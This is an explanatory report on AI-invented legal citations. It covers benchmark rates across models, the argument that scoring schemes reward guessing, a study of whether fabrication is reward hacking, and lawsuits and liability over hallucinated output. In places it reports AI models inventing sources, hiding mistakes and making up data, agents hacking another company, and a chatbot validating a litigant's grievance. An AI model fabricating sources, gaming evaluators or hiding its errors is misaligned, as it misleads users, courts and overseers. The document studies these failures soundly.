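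The fall during 2026 followed the higher penalties of late 2025, but it also coincided with new models and checking tools, so it doesn't show whether sanctions worked either. Charlotin's explanation, that hallucinations are "mostly a technical issue", is plausible, but the database can't confirm it because most entries don't identify the tool, let alone the model version.

Better records of sanctions would help a little. The legal writer Oliver Roberts has proposed that courts report every AI-related sanction to the office that administers the federal courts, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026). These reports would show how often judges impose sanctions and how large they are, but would not include invented citations that nobody notices.

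To separate the effect of penalties from that of better models, researchers would have to check random samples of filings from before and after one court changed its rules, and compare them with filings from a court that did not. Florida and Texas could provide this comparison while the Texas rule remains a proposal. Lawyers in both states can use the same AI models, so if invented citations fell faster in Florida after May 2026, better models alone would not explain the difference.

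## Have the models stopped inventing citations?

No, but the strongest models invent citations much less than ChatGPT did in 2023. Smaller models still invent legal sources often, and even strong models sometimes cite a real source for a claim that does not appear in it. There is little evidence that the court cases caused the improvement.

### The first measurements

Dahl and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic study of hallucinations in legal answers. In one task, a model received a case's citation and year and had to state what the court had decided. According to Demir, general-purpose models hallucinated at least 58% of the time. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), Demir and Canbaz add that the models often failed to recognise their own errors.

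Commercial legal research tools use retrieval, in which the model searches a database and answers from the documents it finds. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that the tools they tested hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, though some sellers had advertised their products as hallucination-free. Retrieval makes it easier to cite a real case, but the search can return the wrong one. Demir and Canbaz point out that the model can also retrieve the right case and still distort or overgeneralise it.

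Both studies measured wrong answers about the law in general, so their figures are not rates of invented citations.

### Eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark for detecting citation errors, also measured how often models invent citations. They collected court filings that contained AI hallucinations and worked backwards to prompts that could have produced them. Then they gave the same 92 prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point.

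One prompt was a request to write an objection to a judge's recommendation that a plaintiff be required to pay the court's filing fees. It included the facts that the plaintiff had no income of her own and shared a bank account with her husband, and an instruction to "cite relevant cases".

The models produced more than 8,000 citations, and the researchers checked them all on CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no case, or if its case name and number belonged to different cases.

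| Model | Share of citations hallucinated |
|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | about 25% |
| Best GPT-4o model, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

The rise after 2024 is unlikely to be due to chance. If GPT-5.1 were only as accurate as the best GPT-4o model, a gap this large would appear in about one in a thousand such experiments.

The eight models wrote 736 documents, averaging about 11 citations each. At that average, GPT-5.1's rate would mean about seven hallucinated citations in every ten documents, compared with one or two for the best GPT-4o model. The true difference is probably larger, because newer models put more citations in each document. If a model's error rate halves but it cites twice as many cases, the filer still has the same number of fake citations to find.

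Newer models also cite less famous cases. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had itself been cited more than 500 times, but for the GPT-4o models the median fell as low as 105. Obscure cases are harder to check, and free databases are more likely to lack them. They may also be harder for a model to reproduce correctly, but that does not explain the rise after 2024, because the GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases and had the lowest error rates.

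These rates leave out real cases that a model misdescribed, so the full error rate is higher. But the prompts come from filings that had already gone wrong, and may be harder than average. The researchers also don't mention giving the models a search tool, so someone who lets ChatGPT search the web may get fewer fake citations.

### Tests of newer models

Since GPT-5.1, OpenAI has released GPT-6 and then the models described in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Running the 92 prompts on these newer models would show whether the rate has fallen again.

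The most recent results come from other countries. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark, tested 33 models on Thai law. In one part, the models had to cite statutes from memory, and the researchers checked every cited section against a collection of Thai laws. All 13 proprietary models invented sections rarely or never, as did two open models from DeepSeek. Several small open models did much worse. Qwen3-8B invented 19.2% of the sections it cited, and a group of models built for Thai invented between 2.0% and 23.8%.

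Near-perfect results on Thai statutes do not guarantee the same on American cases. A country has far fewer statutes than court decisions, so a model has less to memorise.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also tests whether the cited law supports the answer. Of 5,140 citations by 15 models, 53.2% were correct, 1.6% referred to a law that did not exist, and 45.2% referred to a real law that did not support the claim. Someone who checked only that each law existed would have caught about one bad citation in 29. An AI model graded the citations, but three legal specialists who checked part of its work agreed with it 91% of the time.

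The differences between models were large. GPT-5.4, which is newer than GPT-5.1 but older than the GPT-6 models, got 90.3% of its citations right, while Nemotron 49B, an open model, got 23.1%.

Developers also report on their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* listed factuality among the areas where the new models had improved. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model's performance in cases that users flagged. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so a test like this will tend to miss convincing fakes, which are the ones that end up in court.

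### Why models guess

A model could answer "I don't know" instead of inventing a case, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' own tests discourage this. Most of those tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has no idea when someone was born. If it names a day at random, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The table shows its average score under two marking schemes:

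| Response | Right answer 1, wrong answer 0 | Right answer 1, wrong answer −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a day | 0.003 | −0.995 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Under the first scheme, guessing never lowers the score and occasionally raises it, so a developer who trains and selects models for high scores will end up with models that guess. Under the second scheme, a random guess lowers the score on average.

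More generally, if a wrong answer costs *c* points and the model has a chance *p* of being right, a guess scores on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 9, when it is more than 90% sure.

Courts already mark filings in something like the second way, since citing an invented case usually hurts a filer more than citing one case fewer. But courts fine the filer, which doesn't change the marking scheme used in training.

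Lack of information also matters, since a model with accurate information about every case would not have to guess. Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them.

### Does training teach models to invent sources?

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate the two causes by experiment. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse at the goal. Here the goal is an answer with real support, and the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced. An evaluator who doesn't look up the sources will rate a fake as highly as a real one, so training on such ratings could teach a model to make sources up.

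Developers first train a base model to continue text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, usually by training it on example answers, followed by judgments about which answers are better. Naboulsi compared twelve open models, from three families at four points in this process, from the base model to the finished assistant.

The models answered 900 questions, split equally among American federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third of the questions were about well-known sources, a third were about real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no real source. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before the models saw the questions, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

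On the questions about rarely cited sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for finished assistants. Part of this rise is because base models seldom cite anything. One base model gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the assistant built from it.

The clearest result came from changing the prompt and leaving the models alone. Naboulsi asked each question both neutrally and with a request for at least two citations:

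| Models | Fabrication with a neutral question | Fabrication when asked for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.5 points |

The two groups' responses differ by 47.8 points. Answer length does not explain the difference, because when Naboulsi asked the post-trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources, only about 45% of their answers contained a fabrication. Adding three more models reduced the difference to 41.5 points. One of the three, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated much more when asked for citations, so base models do not always fabricate less when asked for them.

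This matters for court filings because filers nearly always ask for sources, as Schwartz did. Telling the model that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation may help. With that instruction, the models Naboulsi tested cited something in 32% of their answers, compared with 68% for the neutral question.

Naboulsi's answer to the question in the title is "possibly, but not proven". One point in favour is that an evaluator who doesn't check sources would reward the behaviour. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, and it scored a finished assistant's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, this fell to 52%, so the score depended mostly on how many citations an answer had.

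Fabrication rose about as much on questions about well-known sources as on questions about rarely cited ones. If models had learned to fake sources when real ones were hard to find, it should have risen most steeply on the rarely cited ones, so this more specific prediction failed. The test with twelve models had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, but the test with fifteen models, which had an 83% chance, didn't find the effect either.

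Most of the increase had also appeared by the first stage of post-training, when the models learn from example answers. Training on judgments about which answer is better comes later, so it can't be the main cause. Post-trained models may fabricate more because they are better at following instructions. If someone asks such a model for two citations and it can't look anything up, it will supply two anyway. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to change the reward during training and see whether fabrication changed with it.

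The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between them. An AI judge with web access decided whether many of the citations were fake. In a check against 150 citations that Naboulsi alone had labelled, it caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were in fact fabricated. The legal results are the weakest because the AI judge had no access to CourtListener. All the models tested were open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how the leading proprietary models behave.

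### When the right case is missing

A lawyer may ask for a case supporting an argument when no such case exists, as Schwartz did. A good research tool would then report that it found nothing.

Demir tested this in October 2026 with multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a passage from an American court opinion that cited a case, but left out the description of the case's holding (what the court decided). The model had to choose the missing holding from five candidates or answer "none of these". In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was correct.

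The test covered six ordinary language models and four "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Results for seven of the ten show the range:

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right (%) | Answered "none" when a holding was right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0 | 9.5 |
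| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6 | 2.1 |

Jev was the most cautious about wrong answers, but it also rejected about a quarter of the right ones. The ordinary models rarely rejected a right answer, but most of them picked a wrong holding more often than not. One would expect this from models trained under a marking scheme that rewards guessing.

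However, the ordinary models in the test were small and cheap. Demir ran those with adjustable reasoning at the lowest setting above none, and made them reply with only the letter of an option. A larger model with time to reason might do much better, so these figures are weak evidence of how well GPT-6.2 Astra would do. Choosing from a list also differs from writing a brief, where a model can invent a case.

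Two models together made fewer errors than one. Gemini alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, the figure fell to 9.4%. In exchange, the share of questions sent to a person for no good reason rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation costs *k* times as much as an unnecessary check, the costs per 100 questions are:

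Gemini alone: 18.4*k* + 3.0

Both models: 9.4*k* + 12.7

The second is lower once *k* is above about 1.1. A lawyer risks a sanction in one case and loses a few minutes in the other, so the extra model is worth having. It added about 1% to the cost of running Gemini.

### Did the court cases cause the improvement?

Some of the improvement came too early for the courts to have caused it. Naboulsi cites Walters and Wilder (2023), who found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of the academic references it produced, while GPT-4 fabricated only 18%. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than two months before Schwartz admitted that his cases had come from ChatGPT.

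The later drop, to 1.23% for GPT-4o, came after *Mata*. But if bad publicity from the courts was pushing the rate down, it should have kept falling in 2025, when courts dealt with hundreds of new cases, and GPT-5.1 did worse. The results for Thailand also point to general progress, since fines on American lawyers give developers no special reason to work on Thai statutes.

Court cases could still affect models by changing what customers buy. Law firms have the strongest reason to care about accuracy because their lawyers pay the fines. Sellers evidently thought accuracy would attract these firms, since they advertised tools as hallucination-free. But Magesh and colleagues' results show that such a claim can be false, and a buyer can't easily test it.

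Products marketed for legal work can also invent citations. In *NitiBench+*, extra legal training reduced the share of invented sections from 14.9% to 11.1% for GLM 5.3 Flash, while general-purpose proprietary models invented almost none.

Products sold to lawyers still come up in court. In October 2026, a federal court in New York reviewed filings by someone who had relied on statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them, Demir reports. In *Gharavi v. Google*, decided in January 2026, a lawyer had cited a Wisconsin case that did not exist. Charlotin records that the court blamed the lawyer's reliance on Bloomberg Law and refused to impose sanctions because the mistake was neither reckless nor in bad faith. That may have been fair to the lawyer, but lawyers have less reason to demand better products if courts excuse these mistakes.

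Buyers probably have even less influence over the developers of general chatbots. Self-represented litigants, the largest group caught, often use free versions, and court filings are only one of many uses for a chatbot.

Developers also have reputations to protect, and OpenAI has shown some willingness to admit publicly that false output is a problem. Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reported that in September the company disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, and set out how it would report future incidents. This doesn't show that the courts were the reason, since invented facts annoy programmers, doctors and students too.

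### Fewer invented cases, or errors that are harder to catch?

Pressure from courts could also have reduced only the errors that courts notice most. A company can remove many invented citations by having software look each one up before the user sees it, but that would not correct false descriptions of real cases.

The court records don't show whether this has happened. The 933 matters with a misdescribed authority make up 42% of the 2,203 in the database, but that figure covers all years. For a rough comparison, Charlotin lists 50 decisions for 9 to 23 January 2026. Of these, 17 (34%) involved misrepresented material, 10 involved false quotations and 47 involved invented cases, with many decisions falling into more than one group. The share of misdescribed authorities may have risen since January, but a sample of 50 is too small to tell.

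Of the 17 decisions with misrepresented material in the January entries, 16 also involved an invented case. The invented case may have led the court to find the other errors, as in the Arizona and Georgia cases. If models stopped inventing cases, the database could therefore miss many misdescribed sources.

Charlotin's own checking also affects the numbers. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not determine whether the plaintiff's brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin's software found at least two, along with several misrepresentations. Better software could therefore increase the recorded share of misdescribed sources even if filers made no more of these errors than before.

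Tests on models provide clearer evidence. In the Colombian study, Nemotron 49B cited a nonexistent law 4.9% of the time and a real but wrong law 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 made these two errors less than 10% of the time combined. So the stronger model chose the right law far more often, rather than just replacing invented laws with wrong ones.

GPT-5.4's errors are still a serious problem for anyone filing a document. At its error rate, a document with 20 citations would contain about two bad ones. Both would probably be real laws that do not support the argument, since the weakest models produced most of the invented laws.

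## Can the cost reach the company that made the model?

The cost can in principle reach the developer, but it rarely has. Courts fine the filer who cites an invented case, and in *Moffatt* the company that deployed the chatbot paid for its answer. A fined lawyer can check more carefully or switch tools, and a deployer can add a filter or turn its chatbot off, but only the developer can change training that rewards guessing.

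The share of losses a developer has to cover affects which errors it fixes. Suppose a better way of training a model would cost its developer $5 million a year and spare other people $20 million in losses. A developer that had to cover all those losses would make the change. If it had to cover only a tenth, it would spend $5 million to save $2 million, so it would probably leave the model as it was unless better accuracy also brought in customers.

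### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life, an American insurer, is suing OpenAI to recover what it spent responding to one self-represented litigant. In its complaint, filed in Chicago on 4 March 2026, Nippon Life (2026) says that Graciela Dela Torre sued it over long-term disability benefits and settled in January 2024. She gave up all further claims, and the court closed the case for good. A year later she told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and he replied that she couldn't.

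Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to Nippon, ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, which the judge denied in February 2025. She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit she had just started against two other companies.

Nippon attributes 31 filings in the first case to ChatGPT. In the second, it lists 44 motions and similar papers, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One filing appears on both lists, so the total is 88, not counting the complaints in the second case. Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 per filing. It seeks that sum, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) points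 out that Nippon did not sue Dela Torre.

The complaint identifies only one invented case, "Carr v. Gateway, Inc., 944 F. Supp. 2d 602", supposedly a 2013 ruling by a federal court in South Carolina. The cited page is from a Tennessee case about overtime pay. The Illinois Supreme Court decided a real *Carr v. Gateway* in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, cited as 944 N.E.2d 327. The invented case has the real one's name, subject and volume number, but the wrong reporter, page, court and year.

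Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about the case, and it gave them the same false citation and year. Dela Torre's filings also contained the small icons that ChatGPT puts beside its headings. Most courts that sanction a filer have weaker evidence that a false citation came from a particular model. The evidence here would be weaker if ChatGPT had searched the web, because it could have copied the citation from Dela Torre's filing, which was by then a public record.

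Nippon makes three claims, and each has a weak point:

- **Interference with a contract.** Nippon must show that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. She had told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge it on 3 January 2025, about four days before Nippon says she began using ChatGPT for legal help.
- **Abuse of process.** This means using court procedure for a purpose it was not designed for, here allegedly revenge. Nippon has to make OpenAI a knowing accomplice.
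- **Practising law without a licence.** The Illinois law that Nippon relies on says that no "person" may do this. Another Illinois law, from 1917, forbids corporations to provide legal services. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, calls it the obvious fit, but Nippon did not invoke it.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. Its motion argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It also said that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself with the help of a tool, and that the judge hearing her own cases could deal with any bad arguments.

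Nippon replied that it had sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tools. To show intent, it noted that OpenAI had described AI agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal after they hacked into another company. That incident is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's settlement.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's help to litigants while calling it a mere predictor of words. The two positions are compatible, since a book of legal forms also helps people without knowing anything. But a manufacturer can be liable for such a product too, so calling ChatGPT a predictor of words helps OpenAI mainly against claims that require knowledge or intent. Nippon's complaint contains no claim for negligence or a defective product.

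The suit was still pending on 9 October 2026. Even a win for Nippon might not make developers liable for hallucinations, because most of the company's costs came from the number of meritless filings.

### Defamation suits

Defamation suits deal with hallucination more directly, because the false statement is itself the wrong. *Walters v. OpenAI* began in May 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

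Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia first refused to dismiss Walters's claim, without giving reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. After the two sides had exchanged evidence, she ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes her order at length. She gave three reasons, each sufficient without the others:

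- **Meaning.** Riehl had seen repeated warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact.
- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was negligent. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable however careful it was.
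- **Damage.** Walters admitted that he had suffered none. He could not claim punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Goldman thinks the case was too weak to show much about stronger ones. The finding on fault depended on gaps in Walters's case, including his failure to answer OpenAI's expert witness. Another claimant could point out that GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than an older OpenAI model in Liu and colleagues' test, which suggests that OpenAI already knew how to build a model that made fewer of these errors. OpenAI could reply that the newer model was better in other ways.

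Riehl's check exposed the error but also prevented the harm that Walters would have needed to prove. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, can point to such harm. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed customers cancelling contracts in late 2024. Some customers explained that they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. The attorney general had never sued it. If those customers hadn't given a reason, the company might never have found out about the false claim.

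Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025, and the two sides then spent months disputing which court should hear the case. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court, according to *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026). The move to federal court came too late, because an earlier letter claiming more than $24 million in damages had alerted Google that it could go there. The judge did not decide whether Google had defamed anyone.

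The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, after its AI falsely linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The two sides settled in August, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI. In October he sued Google for $15 million over false output from its AI. Google asked the court to dismiss the case in November, arguing that Starbuck had misused developer tools to induce the errors. A settlement like Meta's can influence a developer, but it sets no precedent for later claimants.

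### The injunction against Google in Munich

The clearest ruling against a developer comes from a regional court in Munich. In January 2026 someone searched Google for a local publisher's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme. Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, contained accusations that the publisher used disreputable practices such as luring customers into subscriptions. It also connected the publisher and a sister company to other firms. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, some of those connections appeared in none of the web pages the summary cited.

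The publishers sent Google a formal complaint on 2 February, and a search eight days later produced much the same claims. Google argued that it was only passing on other people's content, and that it used a label and source links to tell readers to check.

On 28 May the judges rejected both arguments. They treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google alone controlled the system that generated it. They also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue over claims that existed only in the summary. A Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false AI Overview, but found that the one in that case was not false.

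Google must stop repeating the listed claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per breach. It must also pay 80% of the costs, but the court awarded no damages. The ruling is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. Google could comply by filtering its summaries about two companies, without making the underlying model more accurate.

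### How well do the defences hold up?

Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia but not Google in Munich. Judge Cason considered a journalist who knew that ChatGPT made things up, while the German judges considered a reader who glances at a summary and never opens the links. Readers who only glance are surely more common. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that as users come to trust AI more, courts may find it harder to assume that they doubt it. Better accuracy could therefore weaken the defence that users were warned, because readers have more reason to believe a model that is usually right.

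A general warning is easy for a developer to add, but it doesn't identify which sentence is false. If courts always accepted such a warning as a defense, they would remove most of the legal pressure on developers to fix the errors.

OpenAI's terms of use require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy", as AEI notes. Those terms can limit what a user claims from OpenAI, but Nippon and Walters sued over other people's chats. A company cannot normally use its contract with one person to take away another person's right to sue.

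Nippon says that OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to ban the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, but National Law Review dates the ban to October 2024. The difference matters in the Nippon case. If the 2024 date is right, Dela Torre was breaking the terms from the start. If Nippon's date is right, most of the filings came before the ban, and the later ban suggests that OpenAI had seen the risk.

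OpenAI also argues that the fault lies with people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). This argument is strong against a lawyer who wants OpenAI to pay a fine, because the lawyer promised the court to check the filing, but it is weaker against the opponent who had to answer that filing. Two parties can share fault for one loss, and many American states divide damages between them by percentage.

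### Is an invented case a design defect?

A product liability claim could avoid the question of what ChatGPT or OpenAI intended. The lawyer Eran Kahana argues for this approach in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026). A product has a design defect if it creates a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Kahana says OpenAI should have foreseen that people in legal disputes would ask ChatGPT for advice. Kahana also says a warning does not excuse an unreasonably dangerous design.

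Kahana would judge the controls a company built instead of each sentence its model produces. He proposes systems that always refuse to give legal conclusions about a particular person's case, record how they reached their answers, and state what information they lack about the court and the stage of the case. He acknowledges that no court has yet applied product law to generative AI in this setting.

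Refusals would have prevented many of Dela Torre's filings, but they would also turn away someone with a good claim and no lawyer. A narrower design, better suited to invented citations, would look up each citation before displaying it and mark any it could not find. GPT-5 with search tools identified every nonexistent citation in Liu and colleagues' test. However, a lookup would not catch a real case that the model describes wrongly.

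A bigger problem for Kahana's approach is that the harm is mostly financial. Since *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), Illinois courts have generally refused to compensate purely financial losses in product liability cases. Nippon's losses are mostly legal bills, and filers' losses are mostly fines and fees. The rule does not block suits over chatbots and self-harm, because those involve physical injury.

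The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Companies cannot use their terms of use to exclude this liability.

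However, the directive protects only individuals, not companies. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Applied to the kinds of error discussed here, it would give these results:

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A lawyer's fine for citing an invented case | No, because the loss is purely financial |
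| An air passenger's overpayment after a wrong chatbot answer | No, for the same reason |
| Contracts that a company loses over a false AI summary | No, because the claimant is a company and the loss is financial |
| Illness after following a chatbot's invented medical advice | Possibly, if the false answer counts as a defect in the software |

The last result is uncertain because the directive's introductory text says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the older directive to a newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could make the same argument. The claimant could answer that the software produces its text, while a newspaper only carries it.

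The European Commission had also proposed a law to make it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, which might have helped people with other losses. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Contracts and insurance

Contracts mostly push the cost back towards users. OpenAI's American consumer terms have limited what it owes a user to the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. A business that uses the service under those terms agrees to indemnify OpenAI, covering its costs if an outsider sues over that use.

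Developers indemnify business customers against some claims. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to defend paying customers accused of infringing copyright through AI output, but those promises do not cover output that is merely false. Law firms could demand that companies selling legal research tools, especially companies that advertise their tools' accuracy, make a similar promise about citations. A self-represented litigant using a free chatbot does not have that bargaining power.

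A deployer may be able to recover its losses from whoever supplied its chatbot. Aesthetify, the cosmetic clinic in the Hamm case, lost to the consumer association, but it might be able to pass the cost on to the contractor that trained its chatbot, depending on their contract. If the contractor then sought the money from the model's developer, it would probably face the developer's limits on liability.

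Insurance spreads the cost but doesn't necessarily move it to the developer. Lawyers' malpractice policies generally cover a client's losses from negligence but commonly exclude fines and sanctions. Some insurers want less exposure to AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers including W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to approve their own exclusions.

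Others sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. It pays when a tool does worse than it did in an initial assessment, so it might cover a chatbot that became much less reliable after an update, but presumably not one that had always been wrong 5% of the time.

If insurers charged more to companies using error-prone models, those companies would have a reason to buy better ones, and developers could gain customers by improving accuracy. This could work without any court finding a developer liable. But insurers would need good data on error rates, and companies using the models would have to buy the insurance.

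### Who should pay?

There is a good case for leaving the cost with the lawyer who signs a filing. That lawyer is trained to check citations, knows what each one is supposed to prove, and has promised the court that they are sound. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) notes that the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance tells lawyers to review AI output carefully before relying on it. If lawyers could pass their fines on to OpenAI, they would have less reason to check their citations.

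Developers facing large claims might also stop their chatbots from answering legal questions. People without lawyers filed half of the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025, according to Pierga, and many cannot afford any other help. Nippon has requested an order against practising law in Illinois, which could cut off these answers across the state. New York legislators have taken up a narrower bill that would let users sue if a chatbot poses as a licensed professional, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

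The case for making the developer share the cost is strongest when the filer has no lawyer. The Seventh Circuit wrote in January 2026 that self-represented litigants must also "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy, but many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, and may not be able to pay the other side's costs. The opponent then bears a loss it could not have prevented. A developer can measure errors across millions of answers, and an improvement to the model protects every user.

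Courts could make developers share the cost without weakening the filer's duty to check. They could keep fining filers who fail to check, and also let opponents recover part of their costs from a developer that left out a cheap and effective safeguard. The easiest example is a citation lookup in a product sold for legal research, because the seller knows how customers will use the product. A general chatbot has many other uses, so a court would find it harder to decide which safeguards were reasonable.

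Any such system would need better attribution than courts now require, since most recorded cases don't identify which AI tool was used. Filers would have to keep their chat logs, or developers would have to keep records that a court could match to a filing. People discussing private legal problems might reasonably object to that.

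## Do institutions outside the courts expose invented material too?

Yes, but it is usually outsiders with no duty to check who find it. An academic, a local newspaper and a political news site found invented references in reports that governments had already accepted and published. Science journals and conferences miss most invented references, although some conference organisers began looking for them in 2026. Invented sentences in medical notes are probably the hardest to expose, because often nobody can compare the note with what the patient said.

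### Deloitte's report on Australian welfare penalties

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, for example by suspending their payments. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte's 237-page final report is dated 4 July 2025, and the department published it online later that month.

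Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Rudge told the Associated Press (2025) that he knew at once it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

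On 22 August, 49 days after the date on the report, a journalist sent the department a list of suspect references. DEWR later released the list with its letters to Deloitte. The list included two books that Crawford confirmed she had not written, one of them cited on five pages. It also included a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title. Deloitte had used the article to support a recommendation about software design, but the article was an argument against overly restrictive conditions on welfare.

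Rudge was more worried about a false quotation from a judge. Deloitte's report discussed *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robo-debt", an earlier Australian scheme that automated welfare debts. Tadros and Karp (2025) write in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that it attributed two sentences about the burden of proof to "Justice Davis". The judge's name is Davies, and the paragraphs cited for the quotation do not exist. Deloitte was supposed to check whether the department's system followed the law, so a false statement of the law mattered more than a wrong book title.

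Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance has released. At the end of the project, staff had used ChatGPT and Deloitte's in-house AI tool for two tasks they considered formatting. They asked the AI to shorten a summary of the *Amato* proceedings. They also gave it their source list and draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations in the required style. Reviewers corrected some of the resulting errors and missed others.

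If this account is right, the staff never asked the AI to find a source. Someone who thinks they are only tidying footnotes has less reason to check them afterwards than someone who has asked for new cases, as Schwartz did in *Mata*. Rudge was less charitable and said the authors had cited his colleagues' work without reading it.

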